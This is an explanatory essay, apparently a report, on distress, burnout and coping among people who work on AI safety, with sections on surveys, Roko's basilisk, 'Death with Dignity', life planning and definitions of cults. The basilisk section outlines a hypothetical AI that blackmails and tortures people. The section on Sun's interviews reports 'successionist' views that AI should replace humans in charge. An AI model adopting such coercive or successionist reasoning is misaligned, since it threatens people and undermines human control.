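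The premise that a member's own work makes extinction less likely is easier to attack, because many people in the field doubt it. Elias Schmied, in *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026), lists ways in which AI safety work could backfire. A badly designed regulation might make matters worse, activists might turn the public against their cause, and safety research might help companies build more powerful systems. Concern about AI safety also contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who now works on AI safety, as saying that his own work probably has less than a 51% chance of doing more good than harm.

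The illustration changes a great deal if the same career has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in ten million and a 49% chance of raising it by as much. The expected number of lives saved falls from 800 to 16, or one for every 5,000 hours (two and a half years) of full-time work. Working through a two-week holiday would then save less than a fiftieth of a life. A longtermist can still multiply that by all future generations, but if the odds are this close, a small mistake in estimating them could mean that the career is expected to do harm.

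Schmied adds that trying very hard makes such mistakes more likely. People who have sacrificed a lot for a plan tend to interpret the evidence in its favour, and they have less time to reconsider it. One reader replied that checking your own direction is also a way of trying hard, so the real danger is pressing on without checking. Another suggested that the group could reason well even if its members didn't, as a court can reach a fair verdict after hearing two one-sided lawyers. Schmied answered that nobody gets feedback about their effect on the distant future, so bad arguments may persist. A court also needs someone to argue the other side, and Navaie's small sample suggests that alignment research often lacks such a person. Schmied doesn't say how much less people should work, and he allows that other considerations might outweigh his.

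Julia Wise, who worked for years on the well-being of the EA community, argues that people don't have to judge everything they do by how much it improves the world. In *You have more than one goal, and that's fine*, which effective altruists were sharing by early 2019, she writes that she wants to improve the world but also to enjoy her children and be a good spouse. She sets aside Sunday morning for making pancakes with her children and goes back to work on Monday. If she gives to a friend's fundraiser for a sick uncle, the money comes from the same budget as coffee with friends, and she doesn't ask whether it was the best way to help the world. She has a separate budget for improving the world and is strict about effectiveness when she spends it. She later wrote that she should have said more clearly that people ought to put significant resources into improving the world.

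A utilitarian reader, who thinks everyone's well-being counts equally, objected that Wise had avoided the hard question of why her children should get Sunday morning if they matter no more than other people's. He accepted that people need a healthy personal life in order to function, but he thought that the people who write about guilt are unusually anxious about morality, and that others can skip an expensive coffee without agonising over it. He also suggested that shared standards, such as a pledge to give 10% of income, would spare people daily decisions. Someone replied that people might not stay healthy if they treated their health as a necessary evil, even if it mattered only because it helped them do good. In practice the two sides are fairly close, because Wise sets her donation budget once a year and so weighs a holiday only against other things that enrich her own life.

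In the discussion of Salamon's essay, Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, objected to advice that treats ordinary life and AGI as separate worlds. He argued that parents who want their children to grow up have an ordinary reason to care about AI risk, so working on it need not mean sacrificing personal goals. He also thinks many people need to hear that they could achieve more than they are attempting. Salamon agreed that there is only one world, but she thinks many people feel they should believe in various safety projects without really expecting them to work. If they give up a relationship, or postpone having children as she once did, they lose something they deeply want for a project they only half believe in.

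Even someone who accepts all three premises can reject the conclusion, because an extra hour of work may achieve very little. Greenberg compares people in these careers to Olympic athletes, who would injure themselves if they trained at full intensity every day. Salamon says whether extra work helps depends on how long the emergency lasts. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but it will hurt someone who has a year. It also depends on how well people know what to do. If you will lose your house unless you pay the mortgage, it may be worth working long hours at a job that leaves you stupid. She thinks nobody has such a clear plan for AI, so people would do better to keep the curiosity, friendships and broad skills that might matter later.

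Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, made the best opposing case, though he said he was very unsure of it. He argued that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. Such a person might do the most good by trying 60 and giving up if it proves unbearable, especially if many more people will be available to do the work later. A sensible policy could therefore lead to a high rate of burnout. Salamon said she would agree if all that mattered were a single engineering project lasting a year or two. She doubted that was the case, because newcomers become more useful with time and the field needs people who notice when a project no longer makes sense. Another reader asked her to show how an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles could do more about AI risk than an hour spent thinking about it.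 She had no such calculation, but many people had told her that after joining the movement they lost the ability to have serious hobbies or to enjoy a day at the beach.

Recent forecasts have weakened one part of her answer. In 2022 she could reasonably say that the critical moment was probably more than two years away, but someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's latest timelines can't say that now. She put more weight on the lack of a good plan, though, and that objection doesn't depend on the date.

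The illustration also assumed that every hour was worth the same when it divided 800 lives evenly among 80,000 hours. A researcher's eleventh hour of work in a day is probably worth less than the first, and it may do harm if it produces an error that a colleague spends a morning finding. So a person can believe that AI may cause extinction, and that their career helps, without believing that taking an evening off leads to deaths. How many hours they can sustain is a practical question, and the evidence on it from this field is mostly the experience of people like Salamon and Greenberg.

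### Greenberg's survey

Greenberg's team received between 60 and 110 answers to each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Rodriguez (2026) puts the number of respondents at about 80 in her written summary of the episode. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They worked on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare, building the EA community and other causes, and the published results don't separate the AI safety group from the rest. The median respondent chose six difficulties from the survey's list.

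| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to the work | 28% |
| Fear of death, for themselves or others | 22% |

Fifty-two percent said these difficulties hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg describes people who function but struggle to rest. One respondent described swinging between frantic work and deep burnout with procrastination.

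These results probably overstate the problem by an unknown amount, because people who struggle have more reason to answer a survey about struggling. But people who had already left the field because of burnout would have been less likely to see it. With about 80 answers, most of the larger figures could be off by around ten percentage points in either direction by chance alone. A list also prompts people to report things they wouldn't have mentioned. For example, 22% ticked fear of death, but only about 9% raised it in free-text answers. Above all, the survey had no control group, so it can't show whether these people are worse off than others of their age in demanding jobs.

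Working on the problem also made some people feel better. A few complained that the survey gave them no way to say that the work had improved their mental health. Some had felt hopeless about the risk before they joined, and their anxiety fell once they began to do something about it, however small.

Greenberg explains why the alarm persists in others by comparing them to a friend of his who fears flying but flies often. Normally this much exposure would cure him. It hasn't, because he checks the weather constantly and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he only learns that flying is safe for people who check. Someone who reads every alarming post about AI may be doing the same. Rodriguez pointed out that flying is safe, whereas the extinction risk is real. But reading the posts doesn't make anyone safer, and Greenberg thinks they nearly always just remind people of a danger they already knew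 about. He suggests choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest.

### Extinction risk or an ordinary stressful job

After the survey appeared, a commenter on the EA Forum suggested that people in AI safety are suffering because of long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers, which are common in the field and make people miserable in many others. The commenter called it a flattering story that they suffer because they expect the world to end. The commenter used an AI model to look for similar figures about young academics, most of them PhD students and postdocs.

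Some of the figures come from the journal *Nature*'s surveys of about 6,300 PhD students in 2019 and about 7,600 postdocs in 2020. Smaller studies looked at imposter feelings among 302 PhD students in Australia and loneliness among 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin. The depression figure comes from a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies of PhD students.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
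|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% have trouble | 49% report a long-hours culture at their university |
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% frequent, more than 26% intense |
| Depression | 29%, including hopelessness | 24% with clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32%, including isolation | 24% severe or very severe |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% considered leaving or cutting back | 51% considered leaving because of work-related mental health |

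The similar figures in these rows come from different questions. It is much easier to tick "depression or hopelessness" on a list than to reach the threshold on a clinical questionnaire. The Berlin data also date from the pandemic. Where both groups took clinical questionnaires, the academics may well be worse off. The same meta-analysis found clinically significant anxiety in 17% of PhD students, while Greenberg found that very few of his respondents had a likely disorder. He gave no exact figure, so the comparison is rough.

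Someone replied to the commenter that academia is notorious for bad pay and for having too many PhDs for too few jobs. AI safety has plenty of money, so if its people are just as unhappy, perhaps fear of extinction is the reason. But many people in AI safety don't have secure jobs either, which weakens the argument. A 2025 estimate put the number of full-time workers at organisations that identify themselves with AI safety at about 1,100, though it probably misses a few thousand others. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, many of them part-time or only a few months long. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because one job can last for years and several people may hold the same fellowship place in turn. Still, temporary positions are clearly a large part of the field.

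Getting even a temporary position is hard. MATS, a leading fellowship for AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently only 4% to 7%. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had also done another. Five months after extended funding ended for one group of 18 MATS fellows, about a third were doing independent research, 22% were in PhD programmes, 17% worked at established organisations and 17% were unemployed. The group is too small to generalise from, and MATS also reports that about 80% of its former fellows stay in AI safety. But staying in the field may mean applying for one grant after another, as postdocs often do, though postdocs tend to get contracts that last a year or more.

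Some observers nonetheless think the stakes themselves add to the strain. A senior manager who has worked with many people in the field suggested that burnout can be common even among those who don't work the longest hours, because it is harder to justify stopping. The setting can make this worse. One participant in a 2026 residency at Constellation, a Berkeley office where people from many safety organisations work, burned out quickly, and the workload alone didn't seem to explain it. People in that world hear about AI over lunch, at home and at parties. Greenberg, who lives in New York, has been shocked on visits to the Bay Area by how hard it is to talk about anything else.

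In a 2023 LessWrong post, a psychotherapist with clients in AI safety described six typical cases, which suggest that both explanations are partly right. In three of the six, the person's problems come directly from what they believe about AI. "Bella" is anxious because nobody can tell her when AGI will come or whether it will be safe, and her own therapist makes this worse by treating the fear as irrational. "Francesca", an academic, finds the arguments for extinction risk convincing but doubts herself because so many experts dismiss them. "Alex" quits a job fighting ageing because he thinks AGI will make it pointless.

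"Ezra", by contrast, has just graduated, feels intimidated by how talented everyone is, and gets rejected by every organisation he applies to. He takes an ordinary job to pay his bills and is sad about it. The same could happen to a young historian or actor. "Chang" lives far from any centre of AI safety and feels lonely because his family is only mildly curious about the subject that has taken over his life. "Dmitry", an undergraduate, works harder than he ever has because he thinks nothing else matters, then burns out without understanding what has happened. His case best fits the reasoning that every hour counts, though overwork is common among students.

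The therapist said that none of these problems is unique to AI safety, but that he sees them far more often in clients from the field than in his other clients. This informal comparison is the closest anyone has come to a control group. He didn't say how many clients he had, and he was also offering his services to readers. One reader with no connection to AI safety replied that they had all six problems.

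On this evidence, ordinary working conditions probably explain much of the imposter feeling and burnout. The belief in extinction risk more plausibly adds to the guilt and the trouble switching off, because it gives people a reason to think they shouldn't stop working. A better study would compare fellows on three-month contracts with permanent staff who hold the same beliefs about AI. It could also compare safety researchers with colleagues at the same company who don't expect a catastrophe.

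## Hope, despair and plans for the future

Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, had thought about AI safety for about seven years before it frightened him. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he pictured how things could go wrong in his own life, and for about two months he cried every few days. He compared it to the grief that follows the diagnosis of a fatal disease. He had known the argument that AI is dangerous all along, which suggests that people's beliefs about AI are a poor guide to their feelings about it.

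The anthropologist Beth Singler uses "existential hope" for the expectation that technology will improve human minds and bodies, perhaps ending suffering and death, and that all humanity will benefit. She uses "existential despair" for the expectation that AI will leave people dominated, miserable or extinct.

Despair in this sense differs from a high p(doom), which is only an estimate. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and thinkers due to attend. The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, yet they still planned to attend a meeting about preventing it.

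Clinical depression is an illness that can affect sleep, appetite and interest in everything, whatever a person thinks about AI, but it can get mixed up with despair. In the April 2025 essay *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, LessWrong writer Ruby suspects that predicting doom can make people depressed and that depression then makes all their predictions gloomier.

In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), an article in The Atlantic, Matteo Wong wrote that the pessimists were moving towards "a sort of fatalism". He quoted MIRI's Nate Soares, who said there was no time left to put adequate technical safeguards in place. A fatalist thinks that nothing anyone does will change the outcome, but Soares still wanted to raise the alarm, and his book with Yudkowsky came out the following month.

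### Singler's fieldwork

In research she presented in 2018, Singler looked for moments when people express fear about AI, and asked what form the fear takes and which older stories have shaped it.

To study hope, Singler went to a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university, run by a philosophical society that undergraduates had founded. Between 50 and 60 people came on the second day. Most were young white students, and men outnumbered women about four to one. Singler joined the discussions in a group for newcomers. One speaker, whom she calls E, wanted technology to phase out suffering in every creature that can feel, partly by altering people so that they are happier from birth. Audience members brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel in which a drug keeps the lower classes content. E answered that happy people are more active and less submissive, so they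 would upset such a hierarchy. He told the young academics that writing journal articles wasn't enough, because suffering had to end now.

To study despair, she read LessWrong, mostly without posting, which internet users call lurking.

Singler argues that anxiety underlies both hope and despair. This is obvious for despair, but she thinks it is true of hope too, because people who long for a transformed world are unhappy with the present one. E's urgency fits that. But by this standard almost every reformer is anxious, including someone who cheerfully raises money for malaria nets, so it is hard to see what could count against the claim. Some people at the conference were simply enjoying themselves. DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the Go champion Lee Sedol at the time, and one speaker was pleased to have won a bet about when this would happen.

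Singler's evidence for despair is weaker. Several of the most frightened remarks she quotes come from Twitter, where people made jokes about the *Terminator* films after watching a video of a robot doing parkour. Nothing shows that these people were rationalists. An observer who only reads a forum also misses private messages, deleted posts and everyone who doesn't post, and can't tell whether someone who wrote a bleak comment was cheerful the next day. At the conference, Singler could test her impressions. When she suggested to the newcomers' group that the society's search for an ultimate moral rule sounded rather religious, people firmly denied it.

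### Roko's basilisk

Singler's main example of despair on LessWrong dates from July 2010, when a user called Roko posted an argument that became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. In outline:

1. Someone may one day build a superintelligent AI that prevents a vast amount of suffering and death. The sooner it exists, the more people it helps.
2. Such an AI would therefore want people in its past, including us, to have helped to build it.
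3. It can't change the past, but we can try to predict what it will do. If we expect it to torture everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help, some of us will help out of fear.
4. So it has a reason to carry out the torture. If those people have died, it could torture simulated copies of them.
5. The threat can't influence anyone who has never thought of it, so the AI has no reason to punish them. But anyone who has followed the argument this far is in danger.

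Most commenters rejected Roko's argument that a future AI might torture people who hadn't helped create it, according to LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*. Once the AI exists, torturing people can't make it exist any earlier, so the torture would waste resources. Some theories of rational choice allow an agent to carry out a threat that no longer benefits it. Even then, this kind of blackmail would require each side to know a great deal about how the other reasons, and nobody knows that about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Refusing to give in to blackmail also removes the reason for the threat.

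Roko concluded from his argument that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky then had in mind, though many retellings present it as a way to frighten people into donating to AI research. When a critic said that threats of torture would bring the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) a mob with pitchforks rather than more money, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

The first report of distress concerned one anonymous person at the institute, who had worried about the idea to the point of "terrible nightmares". IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* attributes this report to Yudkowsky, but he seems to have been quoting Roko's post. In his own reply, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and warned, in capitals, that thinking about such blackmail in detail was the only thing that could give an AI a motive to go through with it. He deleted the post, said it had done "actual psychological damage" to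 at least some readers, and banned the subject for several years. He later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but was shocked that someone who believed an idea would get its readers tortured had put it on the public internet.

The ban made the basilisk famous. Outsiders assumed that Yudkowsky had banned discussion of it because LessWrong's members believed it, and the ban kept members from correcting them on the forum. Singler's *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2017) describes "uproar and anxiety" there. The page *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a website critical of the community, quotes Roko as wishing he had never learned about any of these ideas. The page's creator started it because he kept getting emails from worried people who were obsessing over the basilisk even though they knew it was silly.

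In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former readers, 75 of the 1,469 people who judged the argument (5.1%) called it correct, and another 23.1% called it correct but thought its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. About a fifth of respondents had at some time felt anxious about it, and more than half of those said they worried about everything. Of 1,518 people, 93 (6%) said the longest they had spent worrying was a day or more, and 13 said a month or more. People with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely to have felt anxious.

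Some of the 75 believers may have been joking, and eight had said they didn't know what the basilisk was. But the people the idea hurt most may have left the community by 2016 or skipped the questions. The idea probably frightened a small number of people badly, fewer than the ban alone would suggest, and some of them were already prone to obsessive worry. Most readers probably thought it was wrong.

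### "Death with Dignity"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong announcing MIRI's new "Death With Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should help it die with slightly more dignity. Because of the date, some readers hoped he was joking. Yudkowsky endorsed a later comment saying that only the title and the final answer were jokes.

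He measured dignity by humanity's odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds earns one unit. Raising the chance from 50% to 67% moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, which earns one unit. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% also roughly doubles the odds, so it earns about the same, though it is far less likely to save anyone. Dignity rises whenever the chance of survival does, so both measures rank plans in the same order. But measuring dignity makes a tiny improvement to a nearly hopeless situation feel like an achievement, and he hoped this would keep people working rather than quietly accepting death.

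Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that a plan will work just because everyone is doomed if it doesn't. He thought people who make one comforting assumption go on to make more. For example, someone might assume that governments will cooperate, progress will slow and alignment will turn out to be easy. If each independently has a one-in-five chance, that person is planning for a world with a 1-in-125 chance of existing. He told readers not to lie or break other ethical rules to save the world, because such schemes fail in practice. He had partly burned himself out when the odds looked better, and was now trying a little less hard.

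Many readers hated the post. One wrote that it amounted to giving up emotionally, and that nobody would fight as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future. Another said it had brought them to tears. But one reader decided to try to solve alignment after realising that the experts had no plan, and another thought it sane and healthy to no longer have to believe that things would work out.

Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with the strategy but wanted a better name for it. The phrase "dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He had also just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. His alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which players who know they will probably lose work out which cards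 could still save them, their "outs", and play so that they can win if one turns up.

Several commenters pointed out that card players know what is in their deck, while people trying to save humanity may not know all the plans that could work. Someone who wrongly believes that only one plan can succeed may take reckless risks for it and wreck better plans they have never heard of. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. Nobody in the discussion measured how either slogan affected people's work, but the replies suggest that the effect varies a lot from person to person.

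### How members advise one another to cope

Both posts prompted a good deal of advice, which Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* and updated a year later. They warn that what helps one person may harm another. Duncan Sabien, a rationalist writer, suggests that people judge themselves by whether they did their best, so that even failure can't destroy their sense of who they are. The alignment researcher John Wentworth enjoys the difficulty, as a climber enjoys a cliff with no obvious route up. At the Bay Area solstice in December 2022, Clara Collier read out a passage by C. S. Lewis, who wrote that if the atomic bomb is coming, it should find us doing sensible human things, such as bathing the children or playing tennis.

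Ruby compares his situation to having a terminally ill relative, except that he and everyone he loves have the disease. His method comes from acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people learn to accept painful feelings while continuing to do what matters to them. He still enjoys good meals, music and time with his baby daughter. The thought of doom sometimes spoils them a little, but he finds it fades sooner if he doesn't fight it. He rejects any comfort that depends on believing something false, and he refuses to deliberately distract himself. Meindertsma, by contrast, has said that he sometimes needs to stick his head in the sand to function.

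*Not the end of all value*, another LessWrong post, says that some people cope by deciding that alignment is easy after all or that the singularity (the moment when AI transforms everything) will never happen, while others cope by walking away. But people also change their minds because of evidence, and an observer can't easily tell the difference. A sceptic could just as well say that people who predict doom are coping with something.

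### What enthusiasts hope for and fear

Ruby used to expect something close to paradise. A speech at his wedding in 2015 described a time when lovers would never need to die, and until a few years ago he thought that he and the people he loved might live for thousands of years. He still believes AI could be powerful enough to transform the world, but he has lost confidence that people will build it carefully. He mourns, in part, the long life he had expected.

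Many enthusiasts still expect technology to improve and extend human life. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that people will connect their brains to computers and become funnier, more musical and sexier. He takes dozens of supplements a day, hoping to live until medicine can halt ageing. These hopes can seem odd to others. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who reports on San Francisco's AI scene, says that many people don't want to live forever and that most Americans want to work, though perhaps not 40 hours a week.

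In June 2026, Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi of the 80,000 Hours podcast about her off-the-record interviews, each about an hour long, with researchers at the leading AI companies. Some were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, and some thought nobody could stop it. Others wanted to secure their own future before AI creates a "permanent underclass". On this view, people who own little when AI takes over most work will never earn their way up, because nobody will need their labour. Someone who believes this has good reason to get rich in the next few years, and working at an AI company is an obvious way to do it. Singler's claim that anxiety underlies hope fits these researchers better than it fits the students at her conference.

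A few people Sun met hardly cared whether humans stay in charge. One man at a conference workshop said he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge, and he thought superintelligent AIs would be more deserving. Another influential person was more interested in what AIs will do with each other in a thousand years than in what happens to humans next year. Sun calls these views "successionist-lite" and doesn't think they are common inside the companies, but they have prominent defenders. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, has argued publicly that humanity should prepare for AI to succeed it.

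The case for letting AI succeed humanity is that a mind matters because of what it can think and feel, whatever it is made of, so a world of greater minds might be better than ours. Opponents can accept that and still object that we don't let clever people replace less clever ones. The AIs also may not feel anything, in which case nobody would be left to enjoy the better world. Sun worries that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs could affect everyone, and that it is hard to make policy with people who don't agree that humans should stay in control. Her interviews can't show how many researchers think this way, because she spoke to a mixture of friends, acquaintances and strangers, and outsiders can't check what they told her.

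### Savings, children and other plans

The 2026 summit survey covered risk, timelines and how the field should spend its resources, so it reveals little about how the respondents run their own lives. The evidence on personal decisions below comes from named individuals and from people who volunteered their stories online, so it gives examples of what some people do without showing how common those decisions are.

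Wong reported that Soares doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Wong that everything will be automated by the time he could draw a pension, if people still exist. Only Soares's reason depends on extinction, since someone enthusiastic about AI could also expect everything to be automated by then.

Anonymous forum users vary more. One put the chance of doom within 15 years at 5% and said this was enough to be concerned but not enough to cash out a retirement fund. Another put it at about 90% within 20 years and no longer wanted a job as stressful as the last one, because it seemed a bad way to spend the time left. This person admitted to being depressed and didn't think the decision was especially rational. One respondent in the online discussion *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*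 expected AI to make India's cheap labour worthless and planned to emigrate very soon. For this person, short timelines were a reason to have savings, which they thought would last through a few years of severe unemployment.

People also make different decisions about having children. Ruby had a daughter in 2024, though he thinks humanity's chance of surviving may be only 3% to 5%. His wife wrote the baby a letter saying that they might not be able to offer her a good world but hoped to offer her a good childhood. Singler found a Twitter user who had decided against having children for fear that an AI like Roko's would make them suffer.

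Even the people building AI seem unsure how to advise students. Sun asked researchers what an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades should do to prepare for the future. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea and that there might not be many jobs left.

### When a changed plan is proportionate

Whether a person responds sensibly to their beliefs about AI does not depend on whether those beliefs are correct. Retirement saving is a good test because it can be quantified. Suppose a 30-year-old who plans to retire at 65 sees a 25% chance that humanity will be gone by then, a 25% chance that AI will have made everyone rich, and a 50% chance that savings will matter as they do now. For this person, money saved today has only a 50% chance of being useful. Over 35 years, that is like losing about two percentage points of interest a year, which is a reason to save somewhat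 less but not to stop.

If savings had only a 10% chance of mattering, the loss would be more than six percentage points a year, which would wipe out most or all of what shares have typically earned after inflation. Soares's decision therefore roughly follows from his beliefs. But being penniless at 70 would do much more harm than having slightly more money at 35 would do good, so someone that pessimistic might still keep a small pension as insurance.

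The same reasoning is harder to apply to children. In Scammell and DivineMango's collection, Justis argues that AI shouldn't change most people's life plans much. He compares a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse with the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash (about 1%) or of cancer (about 14%), risks that don't stop people from becoming parents. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because cancer mostly kills people late in life and leaves their families alive. Scammell and DivineMango also point out that his argument depends on the near-term risk being fairly small, perhaps below 40%. Above that, a couple has to decide whether a happy childhood is worth having if it may be cut short, and parents who agree about AI could disagree about that.

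How easily a decision can be undone also matters. In their update of November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A student who started university this autumn would not have graduated by then. If the forecasts are right, the degree may be worth much less. If they are wrong, a student who has taken a year out can go back and finish, but someone who has spent their savings or waited too long to have children may not get another chance.

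## What the word "cult" means

If a student drops out of university because of a forecast about AI, their parents may wonder whether the student has joined a cult. Alice Mottola, a theology student with a long-standing interest in cults, said in Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Cults and Social Needs* (2021), hosted by Spencer Greenberg, that people who ask her whether a group is a cult usually mean "Is this group harmful?" But sociologists have mostly used the word for groups with unfamiliar beliefs, harmful or not. Many arguments about cults go unresolved because one person is talking about unfamiliar beliefs and the other about harm.

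Greenberg guessed that people associate five to ten traits with cults, such as unusual beliefs, a charismatic leader and a different way of living, and start to find a group "cult-y" when it has three or four. A vegetarian commune with an inspiring founder could have the three traits named here without hurting anybody.

### Church, sect and cult

The best-known technical definitions come from two American sociologists of religion, Stark and Bainbridge (1979), in *Of Churches, Sects, and Cults*, and from their later work. They compare a religious group with the society around it:

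- A church is a conventional organisation that supports the society's norms.
- A sect is a deviant organisation with traditional beliefs and practices. It has usually split off from a church.
- A cult is a deviant organisation with beliefs and practices that are new to that society.

"Deviant" here only means that the group departs from local norms, so a group can change category by moving to another country, even if its practices stay the same. Pitchford, Bader and Stark point out in *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements* that Catholicism is a cult when missionaries bring it to a non-Christian country, and that the Hare Krishna movement is a sect in India but a cult in France. This definition is useful for studying how new religions begin, but it won't help a worried parent.

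Stark and Bainbridge also distinguished cults by how much they organise people. According to *Cults and Sects*, an audience cult may be just the people who follow a popular author or lecturer. In a client cult, people go to a practitioner for a service, much as they would to a therapist, and only the practitioners are well organised. A cult movement tries to meet all its members' spiritual needs, but movements vary in how much they ask of members, from a few evenings a month to their whole lives.

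Most scholars stopped calling new religions cults after the word became an insult. In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. In *Religious Movements*, the British sociologist Eileen Barker (1986) writes that newspapers had treated new religions individually before the deaths, but afterwards tended to group them together as "cults" and attribute the worst features of each to all of them. Two months after the deaths, a pollster asked residents of Washington, DC, about a list of movements that included one he had invented. One in ten claimed to have heard of it, and over a quarter expressed an unfavourable opinion of it.

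The usual replacement for "cult" is "new religious movement", but many of these groups revive old ideas or come from long-established Asian traditions, and many aren't religious in the usual sense, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *New Religious Movements*. The term isn't quite neutral either. Scholars who use it tend to be sympathetic to the groups, and those who say "cult" tend to be critical, according to *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2020), which mostly uses "controversial religions" instead.

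### The cultic milieu

Small groups with unusual beliefs rarely last long, yet new ones keep appearing. In 1972 the British sociologist Colin Campbell explained this by the population they draw on, which he called the cultic milieu. It consists of people interested in ideas that scientists and churches reject, along with the magazines, lectures and informal meetings that spread those ideas. Campbell had in mind the occult, faith healing, lost civilisations and visitors from space. His entry *Cult* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes the milieu as the point where "deviant science meets deviant religion".

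Suppose a woman goes to a talk on faith healing and meets a man who runs a meditation group. She attends the group for six months, until he loses interest and it folds. By then another member has lent her a book about flying saucers. Two sociologists had earlier described people like her as "floundering among religious alternatives". Campbell thinks such people see some truth in every doctrine and regard each move as progress.

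Nobody runs a milieu, so a person who belongs to one isn't necessarily under anyone's control. Belonging to one doesn't make someone wrong either, since experts sometimes reject ideas they later accept. Geologists, for example, dismissed continental drift for decades. The concept of a milieu is most useful for explaining why small groups keep forming in some circles and not in others. At least one rationalist writer has applied it to the rationalist community.

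### Definitions based on control

Psychologists and former members usually define a cult by how it treats people. Most of their lists owe something to Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist who began in 1953 to interview people who had gone through "thought reform" in the prisons and universities of communist China. He spoke to 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese. In a 1961 book he named eight features of the places that had tried to remake them:

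1. Milieu control: the group controls what members read, hear and say to each other.
2. Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events so that they seem spontaneous or fated.
3. The demand for purity: members must strive for a perfection that nobody can reach.
4. The cult of confession: members must reveal their faults, and leaders can use what they learn.
5. Sacred science: the doctrine is both too holy to question and supposedly proven.
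6. Loading the language: members use stock phrases that cut off further thought.
7. Doctrine over person: if a member's experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience must be wrong.
8. Dispensing of existence: the group decides whose life counts, and outsiders' lives count for less.

Lifton treated these as matters of degree and thought that no group ever achieves all of them completely.

Steven Hassan, an American counsellor, joined the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, whose members became known as Moonies, as a student in the 1970s. After leaving, he helped remove other members by force, but he later gave that up and now favours voluntary counselling. His BITE model sorts methods of control into behaviour, information, thought and emotion. A group may regulate members' sleep, discourage them from reading critics, teach them to chant when they have doubts, and make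 them afraid of what will happen if they leave. Relatives can check for such practices without knowing any theory. Hassan judges a group by whether the overall effect of its practices is to make people dependent and obedient, rather than by a set number of practices, so two people can use the same checklist and disagree.

Janja Lalich, an American sociologist, spent about a decade in a Marxist party in California that she later regarded as a cult. She compared it with Heaven's Gate, a group whose leader and 38 followers killed themselves in 1997 because they expected a spacecraft to collect them. Lalich found four elements in both groups: a charismatic leader, a belief system that promises total transformation, formal rules, and informal pressure from other members. When these reinforce each other, members have what she calls "bounded choice".

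For example, a leader asks a member to move across the country within a week. Nobody threatens her, but she believes the group is saving humanity, all her friends belong to it, and refusing would mean she isn't the committed person she thought she was. She weighs this up and decides to go. Lalich would say she really is choosing, but from options the group has narrowed. Lalich's account explains how intelligent people can obey absurd orders, and it doesn't depend on religion, since it covers a Marxist party as well as Heaven's Gate. It is harder for an outsider to apply, because they have to know which options a member can seriously consider.

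### The dispute over brainwashing

In the 1970s many parents couldn't understand why their adult children would leave university to collect money on the streets for Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, in some cases for up to 18 hours a day. Some parents concluded that the church had brainwashed their children, and paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap them and hold them until they gave up their faith.

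Barker tested the idea of brainwashing in a study published as *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). A member of the movement had suggested the research, but she took about two years to get the terms she wanted, including public funding and a full list of British members from which to draw a random sample. According to Barker (2011), her interviews usually lasted at least eight hours, and she lived in its centres for days or weeks at a time.

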